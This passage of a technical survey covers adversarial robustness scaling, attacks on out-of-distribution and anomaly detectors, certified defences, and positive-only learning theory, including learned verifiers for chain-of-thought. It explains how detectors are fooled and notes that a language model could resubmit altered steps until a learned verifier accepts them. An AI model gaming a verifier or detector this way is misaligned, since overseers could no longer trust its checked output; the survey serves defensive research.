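To see whether photographs have a similar structure, Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most. The remaining directions held about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them still reached about 85% accuracy. When they instead kept the 16 directions with the most variation and all those after the 512th, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%. An ordinary classifier can evidently use many faint features that a small change would erase.

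They also varied the number of training images while keeping the total computation fixed. They measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which the network's structure guarantees a correct answer under every permitted change. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data added about five points. Extra computation on the same data helped much less and its benefit levelled off, so the amount of data limited certified accuracy more than computation did, at least for these networks.

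But more data doesn't always help. Prach and Lampert cite a 2021 analysis by Min, Chen and Karbasi, in which extra examples could make a robustly trained linear classifier worse on new data, or make it worse before making it better. Extra examples can therefore widen the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. Longer training can also hurt. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes "robust overfitting", in which continued adversarial training improves results on the training set but lowers robust performance on new inputs.

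### What more data and computation have bought

The highest confirmed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71% when each colour value can change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set this record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists their model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for a modified version of the same model, but a stronger attack reduces that figure to 73.10%, according to RobustBench.

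Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel calculates that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models classify 93.65% of these images correctly on average, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

An influential 2018 method, trained on the 50,000 original images, has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard. The current record holder scores about 30 points higher, using a larger network, better training methods and an additional 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the original set. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

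Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data of perfect quality, matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their record. This forecast assumes current methods, so better algorithms could reduce the computation needed.

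Part of the remaining error comes from the test, because limiting the size of each change doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

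*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of attacks than earlier studies. It tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks made visible changes, such as laying patterns over a picture, and did not depend on the model's internals. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by about 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data, and the fitted line drops from 36% at the small end of the range to 23% at the large end. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of about 13 percentage points, but the models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images.

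The trend is more encouraging for language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports how much computation it took to train spam classifiers until a strong automated search for misleading text succeeded less than 10% of the time. The amount grew with model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. It fell as a share of the computation used to train the original model, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But this held only when training included a strong search. No model reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack that tried random tokens.

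## How do out-of-distribution detectors fare under attack, and how much data would a robust one need?

An attacker can fool a classifier by altering a photograph of something the classifier knows, but to get past a novelty detector, the attacker has to start with something the detector would normally reject. For example, the detector in a system that reads traffic signs should reject a picture of a mailbox. If a slight change to the picture makes the detector accept it, the system may read the mailbox as a speed limit sign.

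Image researchers usually call these systems OOD detectors. Many of these detectors reuse an ordinary image classifier, which assigns a probability to each class it knows. The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence, and the detector treats low confidence as a sign that the image is strange.

Suppose a detector gives each image x a strangeness score s(x) and accepts x when the score is below a threshold. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes s(x + δ) as small as possible without changing any colour value by more than a limit ε. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which starts from a random change within the limit, follows the gradient to lower the score, and after every step trims any change that exceeds ε.

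The false acceptance rate under attack is the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector accepts after some permitted change. A search may miss such a change, so the measured rate can be lower than the true one.

The attack works very well on detectors not designed to resist it. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested two leading detectors that caught close to 85% of unaltered OOD images but missed up to 99.8% once the images were altered. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, changed each colour value by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest change most image files can store. They also altered ordinary images so that detectors would reject them. Ten steps of the search raised one strong detector's false acceptance rate by more than 95 percentage points.

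### Training on outliers

That detector was Outlier Exposure, a method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. It trains the classifier on ordinary images and a large collection of unrelated ones, called outliers, so that it gives every class the same probability when the input is an outlier. The outliers don't have to come from the same source as the strange images the detector will be given later.

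*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers as the 1/255 attack, changes this method in two ways. It uses adversarial training on half of the outliers, so that the network learns to reject altered versions too. It also selects outliers that are harder to reject, because most random outliers look nothing like the ordinary images, and the network soon rejects them easily and learns little more from them. Before each of 100 rounds of training, ATOM draws 400,000 outliers, ranks them by how ordinary the current network rates them, and trains on 100,000 from near the top of the list. For CIFAR-10 it skips the top 50,000, because some of those may belong to one of the ten classes.

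The researchers tested ATOM with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and six other image collections as the OOD data. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate. One attack changed each colour value by up to 8/255. Another made 75 versions of each image, each with a different standard corruption such as blur, noise or fog, and kept the version that the detector scored as most ordinary. This is a best-of-N search with N = 75, and it requires only the detector's scores. The table shows average false acceptance rates.

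| Training method | Unaltered | Best of 75 corruptions | Small changes | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 3.66% | 56.25% | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| ATOM without altered outliers | 1.87% | 30.58% | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| ATOM without selecting outliers | 2.65% | 42.28% | 44.31% | 65.17% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% | 38.89% |

Selecting better outliers does not help against small changes to the input unless the network also trains on altered outliers. Doing both cuts false acceptances under that attack by about four-fifths, but the result depends on how much the attacker searches. The standard attack took 40 steps from one random start. When Chen and colleagues used 100 steps and five random starts, ATOM's false acceptance rate rose to 26.88% for small changes and 42.86% for both attacks combined.

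The averages also combine very different results from the six collections. Under the small-change attack, ATOM accepted 0.38% of images cropped from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, but 52.76% of images made by shrinking whole LSUN photographs. An attacker that can choose its starting image would use the shrunken ones and succeed more than half the time.

ATOM's training used 50,000 ordinary images and up to ten million outliers, drawn from a collection of nearly 80 million. A larger collection was not necessarily better. When the researchers switched to one with about 1.3 million images, the false acceptance rate for slightly altered images fell to 7.46%, although the rate for unaltered images rose from 1.69% to 4.08%. The smaller collection contained far fewer images that closely resembled the ordinary ones.

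### The number of ordinary examples in a simple model

Chen and colleagues also analyse a case where they can calculate how many examples are enough. Ordinary inputs have d coordinates and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. When d is large, nearly all of them lie about σ√d from μ. The detector accepts every input within some radius of its own centre.

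OOD inputs can have any distribution, as long as almost all of them lie farther from μ than

σ√d + σγ + ε√d.

The number γ is the margin. The last term allows for the attack, because changing each coordinate by at most ε moves an input by at most ε√d in total. A detector that accepts only inputs within σ√d + σγ of μ therefore rejects every OOD input that starts beyond the full distance, including the last term, even after the attacker has altered it.

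With d = 10,000, σ = 1 and γ = d^(1/8) (about 3.16), ordinary inputs lie about 100 from the centre. The ideal ball has a radius of about 103 and wrongly rejects fewer than one ordinary input in ten thousand. If ε is 0.1, OOD inputs have to start at least 113 from the centre.

The detector has to learn where the centre is. The average of n examples misses μ by about σ√(d/n), and this error has to be small compared with the margin σγ. Otherwise the ball sticks out too far on one side, which an attacker could exploit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the detector therefore needs about d/γ² examples, or 1,000 in this case. The researchers prove that this many examples are enough. They state without proof that a robust detector needs at least this many.

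These 1,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions are far fewer than the 10^20 that a union of small balls could need in only twenty dimensions. The learner needs fewer because it already knows that the ordinary region is a ball, so it has to estimate only the centre and radius.

The guarantee also holds when a planner chooses the inputs. If every OOD input starts outside the required distance, a successfully trained detector accepts none of them. But the guarantee depends on every harmful input being far from μ. Like a density threshold, the ball accepts inputs at the centre of the cloud, so a harmful input there would be accepted without any attack.

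### What outliers can replace

Outliers can reduce the number of ordinary examples needed from about d/γ² to about d/γ⁴, which is 100 in the same case. The outliers have to surround the ordinary inputs. In the model, the useful ones lie on a sphere around μ, somewhat farther out than the ordinary inputs, with at least some share of them in every part of the sphere. The learner gets a rough centre from the ordinary examples, then moves the ball to avoid the outliers. If the ball is off-centre, it contains some of the outliers on one side, so the learner can tell which way to move it.

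Most outliers in a real collection are too far away to help, and a few are actually ordinary inputs. The model includes both kinds, and the learner discards them by keeping only outliers at a suitable distance from the rough centre. This filter simplifies ATOM's selection step.

The general bound on the number of outliers required is much less encouraging, because it grows like exp(Cγ⁴), where C is a constant the proof does not specify. In the example γ⁴ is 100, so C = 1 would give about 10^43 outliers, and C = 0.1 about 22,000. These figures ignore other factors, including a penalty when useful outliers are scarce. Outliers reduce the number of ordinary examples needed by a factor of γ², so a larger reduction also means a larger exponent in the bound.

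The bound falls sharply if the useful outliers cover the sphere evenly. The learner can then find the centre by averaging them, which takes about d/(γ²ν²) outliers in total, where ν is the share that is useful. If a tenth are useful, the learner needs about 100,000 outliers. But engineers who could produce outliers evenly spaced around the ordinary data would already know a good deal about where that data lies.

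Both results with outliers also assume a very weak attacker. The proofs require ε to be at most about σγ²/d, again ignoring constants. In the example, that is a thousandth of the ordinary variation in each coordinate. The result for ordinary examples alone has no such limit, because a larger ε just increases the required distance.

### What carries over from robust classification

In Schmidt and colleagues' two-cloud model, an attack raises the number of examples needed. The ball-shaped detector's bound is d/γ² examples with or without an attack, because even unaltered OOD inputs can come from any direction, so the detector already needs an accurate centre. The attacker's budget ε only widens the gap required between ordinary and OOD inputs, and extra examples can't make up for a gap that is too narrow.

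Adversarial training does carry over, as ATOM's results show, but training against one kind of altered image doesn't protect against another. When Sehwag and colleagues attacked classifiers trained on altered ordinary images, attacks that started from OOD images were up to four times as successful as those that started from ordinary ones. Adding a small number of altered OOD images to the training data made the classifiers more robust, even against OOD collections left out of training.

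Attacks can also make a detector reject ordinary inputs. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) altered ordinary CIFAR-10 images by up to 2/255 and found that ATOM then classified none of them correctly. The changes triggered the part of the network that flags an image as strange. An attacker could use this to disrupt a system with false alarms.

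Robust classifiers usually lose accuracy on unaltered images, but ATOM classified 95.20% of them correctly, compared with 94.39% for an ordinary network of the same design. ATOM has to resist changes only to the outliers, so it can still use faint features to tell one ordinary class from another.

### Guarantees from interval bounds

A search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that none exists. Certified detectors come with a proven limit on what any attack within a given budget can do.

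*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation to calculate such limits. Suppose a neuron calculates 4a − 3b from two colour values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.01. Without an attack, the output is 1.4. It is lowest, at 1.33, when a is 0.49 and b is 0.21, and highest, at 1.47, when a is 0.51 and b is 0.19. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and the calculation continues to the end of the network.

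The final intervals limit how far any class's raw score can rise above another's, and therefore how confident any attack within the budget can make the classifier. For example, if no class can lead another by more than 1, the confidence of a ten-class network is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)), or about 23%.

The intervals are often wider than necessary. If two neurons perform the same calculation and a later one subtracts their outputs, the true result is always zero. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated, so in the example above it gives a range from −0.14 to 0.14. These errors build up over many layers, and the guarantee can become useless even if the detector is robust. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, therefore adds the confidence limit to the training objective, so that the network learns weights that keep the limit low on outliers.

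They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 50%. Attacking the OOD images gives an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC, and interval bounds give a lower limit. In the results below, CIFAR-10 is the ordinary data, the OOD images come from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and each colour value can change by up to 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

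| Training method | Unaltered AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| GOOD, confidence limit on 80% of outliers | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, confidence limit on all outliers | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

In the last row, the true worst case lies between 54.2% and 54.7%, which is hardly better than guessing. The detector is also much worse than Outlier Exposure on unaltered images. One reason is that the outliers still included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence on all the outliers also lowers confidence on ordinary images. The version in the middle row reduces this effect by dropping the worst-case requirement for the hardest fifth of the outliers.

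Guarantees are much stronger when ordinary and OOD images look very different. With photographs of house numbers as the ordinary data and a budget of 0.03, GOOD's guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% on all four OOD collections in the main comparison. With handwritten digits as the ordinary data, the detector had an AUROC of 99.0% on letters, although it had never trained on them, but its guaranteed AUROC at a budget of 0.3 was only 3.3%.

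Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on 50 million outliers, a thousand for every ordinary training image in CIFAR-10. They warn that a weak attack can make a detector look robust. The network's output may be flat around an out-of-distribution image, so a gradient search has no direction to follow even when a successful change exists nearby. To find such changes, they started the search from several points and reused attacks that had worked on other networks.

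### Guarantees from added noise

Franco and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which works with any network. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each one and averages the network's outputs. Images that differ only slightly produce heavily overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. Classifiers handle noisy images badly, so the researchers first cleaned each copy in a single step with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images.

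Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the averaged confidence in the top class is p, which must be above 50%. Let z be the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve contains a share p of its values. For any change whose overall (Euclidean) length is less than σz, the averaged confidence stays at or below

p + z√(2/π).

With p = 60% and the study's σ of 0.12, the limit is about 80% and holds for changes up to 0.03 in length. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length is about a seventh of one brightness step out of 255. The 8/255 budget in the ATOM experiments allows changes up to 1.74 in length, more than fifty times as long. If p is above about 66%, the formula gives a limit over 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

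The guarantee covers the averaged system, not the original network. It is also statistical, because nobody can average over every possible noise pattern. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error.

Their full system, DISTRO, reached a guaranteed AUROC of 88.97% by this method, but the figure is hard to interpret. The permitted change differs from image to image and shrinks to almost nothing when p is just above 50%. When p was 50% or less, the researchers set the score to zero, so an OOD image with no guarantee counted as one the detector was certain to reject.

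DISTRO also includes a separate network certified with interval bounds. At a budget of 0.01, its guaranteed AUROC was 59.53%, averaged over several OOD collections. ProoD, an earlier system with the same certified network but no denoiser, had a guaranteed AUROC of 59.56%. The denoiser helped against actual attacks, raising AUROC from 64.22% to 83.24%. But the researchers note that random noise makes standard attacks less effective, so a search designed to cope with the noise might lower the 83.24% figure.

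Franco and colleagues also attacked the earlier defences again. ATOM's false acceptance rate was 62.65% at a budget of 0.01, compared with 20.55% in the original experiments, where the budget was three times as large. The original figure could still be right, because the two experiments measured strangeness differently. Franco and colleagues used the classifier's confidence so that they could compare all systems in the same way, whereas ATOM was designed to use the output of an extra class reserved for outliers. Engineers who adopt a robust detector have to keep the score its designers trained, or its robustness may disappear.

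### Eight examples and a borrowed network

Recent detectors can work with very few ordinary examples because they rely on networks already trained on large image collections. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies one that looks for defects in manufactured goods. It divides each picture into about a thousand patches and uses DINOv2, one such network, to convert each patch into a list of features. It measures the distance from each patch to the most similar patch in the ordinary examples. The picture's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances.

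This score is hard for a search to follow because the most similar patch changes as the picture changes. Khan and Krawczyk got around this by training a small network to predict the distances, then searching against its predictions. The attack altered ordinary pictures to look defective and defective ones to look ordinary, with a budget of 8/255. These are the average AUROC figures for MVTec-AD, which covers fifteen kinds of object and material.

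| Ordinary examples | Unaltered | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 20.8% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 23.9% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 25.8% | 76.2% |
| 8 | 98.0% | 23.5% | 82.6% |

One example is nearly enough when there is no attack. Under attack, the undefended detector usually ranks defective pictures as more ordinary than good ones, and eight examples help it hardly more than one. More examples help only with the defence, which has two parts. The system scores eight slightly shifted versions of each picture and takes the median score for each patch, because an attack tuned to one division into patches works less well on another. It also uses a small network trained on altered copies of the ordinary examples to restore the original features.

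The improvement is less steady on VisA, another collection of industrial images, where the defended AUROC rose from 51.6% with one example to 61.8% with four, but only to 62.0% with eight. Khan and Krawczyk also tried an attack that accounted for the defence. With four examples from MVTec-AD, it reduced the AUROC from 76.2% to 67.1%. PatchGuard, a detector trained on altered images and the whole training set, scored 68.3% under the standard attack. The few-shot detector is therefore roughly as robust with four examples, but it also depends on all the images used to train DINOv2.

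Part of the drop in these figures comes from altering ordinary pictures, so an attacker who controls only the defective ones would damage the ranking less.

### New attacks instead of altered ones

All of these tests slightly alter known images. Designers of network intrusion detectors sometimes alter known attacks in the same way to estimate how well a detector would catch an entirely new one. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, originally planned to do this too, and included unseen attacks only to check the method. The detectors resisted the altered attacks but missed most of the unseen ones, so Zaro made this difference the subject of the study.

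The data contain 82 measurements of each network connection, such as packet sizes and timings. Zaro trained four classifiers to separate benign traffic from six families of attack, including port scans, botnets and password guessing, and set each classifier's threshold to give 1% false alarms. The simulated attackers could alter the 42 measurements they would plausibly control, typically by up to a factor of about two. To test detection of new attacks, Zaro left out one family at a time, retrained the classifiers on the other five, and measured how much of the missing family they caught.

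Under the strongest alterations within that budget, the four classifiers still detected between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks. Their average detection rates for unseen families were much lower:

- 76.2% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees;
- 40.2% for XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors;
- 25.8% for a convolutional network;
- 22.8% for a transformer.

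For the tree-based classifiers, Zaro also solved the evasion problem exactly and confirmed the results, so a weak search does not explain the difference. In a second traffic collection, each classifier again detected unseen families less often than altered known attacks, with gaps of 16 to 68 percentage points.

An altered port scan still resembles the thousands of port scans the classifiers trained on, but a new family of attacks can differ from benign traffic in measurements they learned to ignore. Training on known attacks does not seem to fully explain why the four main systems, all classifiers, miss unfamiliar ones. Zaro also tested two novelty detectors trained on 80,000 benign connections and no attacks, and they did not close the gap between detecting altered attacks and detecting new families.

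## Can a detector trained only on good examples avoid accepting any bad one?

A detector can avoid all false acceptances if it accepts only inputs that must be good given its examples. Learning theorists call this the closure rule, and the union-of-balls and convex-hull detectors both follow it. The learner starts with a concept class, here a collection of regions, any of which might be the true set of good inputs. It discards every region that leaves out an example, then accepts an input only if all the remaining regions contain it. If the regions are intervals and the pump's readings run from 41 to 62 degrees, every remaining interval includes that range and no other temperature is in all of them, so the detector accepts exactly 41 to 62.

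This rule never lets in a bad input, provided that the true region is in the class and every example is good:

1. The true region contains every example, so the learner never discards it.
2. The detector accepts an input only if every remaining region contains it, and the true region is one of those.
3. Every accepted input is therefore in the true region.

The proof doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so it covers a planner with complete information about the detector and unlimited search time. As with the union of balls, collecting more examples only reduces false alarms.

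No learner with the same guarantee can accept more inputs. If a remaining region excludes an input, that region could be the true one, and a learner that accepted the input would then be wrong.

### What a box costs

Suppose the pump has 100 sensors and its safe region is a box, meaning that each sensor has a lower and an upper limit and any combination of readings within those limits is safe. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the class of boxes is closed under intersection. The closure rule accepts the smallest box that contains all the examples. To apply this rule, the detector records the lowest and highest reading from each sensor and rejects any input with a reading outside its sensor's range.

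Let k be the number of sensors and ε the permitted false alarm rate. The true box has 2k faces. Just inside each face, mark off a slab that contains a share ε/(2k) of ordinary inputs. If at least one example lands in every slab, the learned box reaches into all of them, and the ordinary inputs it misses add up to at most ε. All m examples miss a given slab with probability at most e^(−εm/(2k)), so the chance that they miss at least one slab is at most 2k × e^(−εm/(2k)). Setting this equal to δ gives the textbook bound:

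m = (2k/ε) ln(2k/δ).

For 100 sensors, 5% false alarms and 99% confidence, this is 4,000 × ln(20,000), or about 40,000 examples. If the engineers only need the false alarm rate to average 5%, 3,999 examples are enough, because a new input falls outside the box only if it sets a new high or low on some sensor. After m examples, the probability of that is at most 200/(m + 1).

These are modest numbers for 100 dimensions, because the learner has only 200 limits to find.

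For any class that is closed under intersection and has VC dimension d, the closure rule needs about (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor. For boxes, d = 2k. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) proves a version with explicit constants: after m examples, the error is at most (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ. The standard bound for labelled examples has an extra factor of ln(1/ε). The closure rule avoids this factor because its accepted region only grows as examples arrive, so its errors can only shrink. For the 100 sensors, Hanneke's formula gives about 86,000 examples, twice the textbook figure. Hanneke's figure grows more slowly with the number of sensors, but it is smaller than the textbook figure only beyond about 6.6 million sensors.

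Neither formula contains the planner's density ratio, because the detector makes no false acceptances for a search to find.

### A pocket inside the box

All of this depends on the true region being a box. Suppose the pump circulates hot water for heating. If it draws in very hot water too fast, bubbles can form and damage it. The pump can safely run fast or hot, but not both at once, so the true region is a box with one corner missing. The operators know this and run the pump fast only when the water is cooler. Their 40,000 readings include the top speed and the top temperature, recorded on different days, so the smallest box around those readings includes the unsafe corner.

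Under the operators' routine, the detector makes no false acceptances because nobody tries the dangerous combination. But a planner told to deliver as much heat as possible chooses the corner of the box where flow and temperature are both highest, which is that combination. More examples don't help, because they are all good and so can't fall in the dangerous region, and each new extreme only widens the detector's limits. With 100 sensors, the box has 2^100 corners, about 10^30, and 40,000 readings can test very few of them.

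The engineers could enlarge the class to include boxes with a pocket missing. If the pocket can be anywhere and of any size, it might contain any input outside the sample, so the closure rule accepts only the examples. If the engineers know that any pocket is a ball of radius r, the rule can accept an input only when an example lies within r of it. Otherwise the ball of radius r around that input would contain no examples and might be the pocket. The detector would then need at least as many examples as one that accepts a union of balls of that radius.

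*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows how much error a tiny pocket of wrongly accepted inputs can cause when inputs react to the detector. In the paper's model, the learner publishes its rule, and each rejected input may then move to an accepted one within its reach. For example, a rejected loan applicant might pay off a debt to qualify. The learner makes an error if it misclassifies an input after the move. An input that can reach several accepted points moves to a bad one if any of them is bad.

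In one of their examples, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everything from 1/4 to 3/4 is good except a single point b, chosen at random, and everything else is bad. Good inputs can't move, but the bad ones below 1/4 or above 3/4 can move anywhere. No finite sample reveals b. If the learner accepts a region no longer than 1/4, it rejects at least half the good inputs, so its error is at least 25%. If it accepts a longer region, it has at least a 50% chance of accepting a bad point. When it does, all of these outer inputs move to an accepted bad point, and the error is at least 50%. Either way, the expected error is at least 25%. In the passive setting, the same class is easy to learn from labelled examples.

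Attias and colleagues also prove that if the class is closed under intersection, the closure rule needs only the usual number of labelled examples, however the inputs can move. Every place an input could move to is good, so the detector's only errors are rejecting good inputs that can't reach the accepted region.

The condition that every example is good matters as much as the choice of class. If one logged reading in 10,000 came from a fault nobody noticed, a sample of 40,000 would contain about four such readings. The box would expand to include them and everything between them and the good readings.

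### Which classes can a learner handle?

Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable* described a learner that gets only good examples, can ask about inputs of its choice, and must never accept a bad one. Valiant's paper usually gets the credit for introducing PAC learning, in which a learner instead sees both good and bad examples and may make a few errors of each kind. Valiant defended the restriction to good examples by remarking that people may want to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed without discussing those of non-elephants.

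Natarajan, Shvaytser and Kivinen worked out which classes remain learnable without the questions. Their condition concerns an enlarged class, made up of the original class's regions and every overlap of finitely many of them. A learner with only good examples can avoid all false acceptances and keep false alarms low, whatever the ordinary distribution, if and only if the enlarged class has a finite VC dimension. (If inputs are strings of yes-or-no features, the dimension must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features.) The members of the enlarged class are the regions that the closure rule can produce, and if there are too many of them, fitting the sample is no evidence that the detector will accept new good inputs.

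Boxes pass this test because the overlap of any boxes is itself a box. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, fail it, even though their own VC dimension is only three and they are easy to learn from labelled examples. Their overlaps include every convex polygon, and for any finite set of points on a circle, some convex polygon contains any chosen subset and excludes the rest, so the enlarged class has infinite VC dimension. For half-planes, the closure rule accepts the convex hull of the examples, which is why the hull can fail when ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a disc.

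Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, the class of rules that each accept every point except one, also fails this test. Hanneke and colleagues show that being able to ask about chosen inputs lets half-planes pass, but not this class.

Allowing a small rate of false acceptances doesn't make more classes learnable. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) credits Geréb-Graus with showing in 1989 that the same condition applies when a learner with only good examples is allowed a small rate of both false acceptances and false rejections. The closure rule can learn every class that any such learner can, so protecting against a planner doesn't reduce the set of learnable classes. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that the condition is also the same when good inputs are known to make up at least a certain share of the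 total.

### Checking a chain of reasoning

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly what it takes to avoid every false acceptance. In this paper, a verifier is a program that takes a problem and a proposed solution, such as one written by a language model, and checks each step in turn. It accepts the solution if it accepts every step. The learner has a class H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect.

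The easiest goal is to judge random solutions. The learner sees solutions drawn from some distribution, each marked as correct or with its first faulty step, and picks any verifier that fits them. The usual passive bound applies, so the number of examples needed grows with ln|H|. However, Balcan and colleagues warn that such a verifier isn't safe to use for feedback. If it rejects the seventh step of a language model's solution, the model can replace that step and resubmit until the verifier accepts. The bound doesn't cover the final solution because it comes from a search rather than from the training distribution.

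The same number of training problems can be enough to withstand this kind of search if the learner sees every reference solution to each one. Any step that departs from all of them counts as a mistake, so the learner can generate a bad example for every possible first wrong step. A problem with one ten-step solution and 1,000 options for each step gives about 10,000 labelled steps. Every faulty solution has a first step that departs from the reference solutions, and a verifier that accepts the whole solution must accept that step. One training problem is therefore enough to rule out any verifier that a planner could fool on that problem.

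With this approach, the verifier rejects correct solutions that aren't in the reference set, and the set of possible steps has to be finite. The guarantee covers most problems from the training distribution, but not all, so a planner that can choose its own problem might find one of the exceptions. The verifier also has to be so capable that, if each problem has a single reference solution, anyone can find it by trying every possible step until the verifier accepts one, then doing the same for the next.

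When problems have too many correct solutions to list, the training data may include only one, picked at random, for each problem. For this case, Balcan and colleagues use the closure rule, which accepts a solution only if every verifier that fits the examples accepts it. The rule never accepts a faulty solution to any problem, but the bound on the number of examples grows with |H| instead of its logarithm. The table gives their bounds for a class of 2^20 (about a million) verifiers at 99% confidence.

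| What the learner sees | Examples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions, marked correct or faulty | about 1,850 | Right on 99% of random solutions |
| Every reference solution to each problem | about 1,850 | Right on every possible solution, for 99% of problems |
| One random correct solution to each problem | about 727 million | Never accepts a faulty solution; accepts at least 90% of correct ones, for 99% of problems |

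No algorithm can avoid the dependence on |H| in general. Balcan and colleagues prove this by dividing all the possible solutions to a single problem into |H| groups of about equal size. Each verifier rejects one group and accepts all the others. One verifier, picked at random, is perfect, so the group it rejects is the faulty one. A correct solution eliminates only the verifier that rejects its group, so after |H|/4 examples at least three-quarters of the verifiers are still possible. To accept even half of the correct solutions, the learner must accept some from at least a third of the groups it hasn't seen. The faulty group is equally likely to be any of these unseen groups, so the learner has at least a one in three chance of accepting faulty solutions. With 2^20 verifiers, a learner with fewer than about 260,000 examples can't accept half of the correct solutions without running this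 risk.

The same class would be trivial to learn in the passive setting. Only about one random solution in a million is faulty, so a verifier that accepted everything would almost never be wrong. But a planner needs to find only one faulty solution to make that verifier fail.

This is the class of "everything except one point" again, with groups in place of points. Intersections of its sets can leave out any collection of groups, so adding them to the class gives it a VC dimension of about |H|.

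If the class is closed under intersection, the number of examples again grows only with the logarithm of |H|. Suppose solutions can use 20 axioms, and each verifier has its own list of approved ones. There are again 2^20 verifiers, but the overlap of any two lists is also some verifier's list. The closure rule approves exactly the axioms that have appeared in a correct solution, so it wrongly rejects a solution only if the solution uses an axiom that never appeared in training. The slab argument, with 20 axioms in place of the 2k faces, gives about 152,000 examples for the guarantee in the table's last row, which is nearly 5,000 times fewer.

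The axioms have the same weakness as the box, because two steps may each be sound but go wrong together. Another of Balcan and colleagues' examples deals with this by tracking the whole situation. In the puzzle where a farmer must ferry a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river, a state records which bank each of them is on, and the learner approves only moves between states that it has seen in correct solutions. Because each state includes everyone's position, the learner can't overlook a dangerous combination. But n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each a possible move, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of pairs. The puzzle has 16 states and therefore 120 pairs.

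The guarantee also assumes that one candidate is perfect, which is hard to believe if the candidates are language models. For the first two rows of the table, Balcan and colleagues give bounds without this assumption. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the learned verifier is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best candidate.

### Does the detector have to belong to the class?

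The closure rule can produce a region that isn't in the class, such as a polygon when the class consists of half-planes. A proper learner has to choose a member of the class. Engineers might require a proper learner if their equipment can run only certain rules. Natarajan showed in 1987 that a proper learner can avoid all false acceptances only if the class contains the closure of every sample. He conjectured that this condition is necessary even if the learner may falsely accept a small share of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues have now refuted the conjecture.

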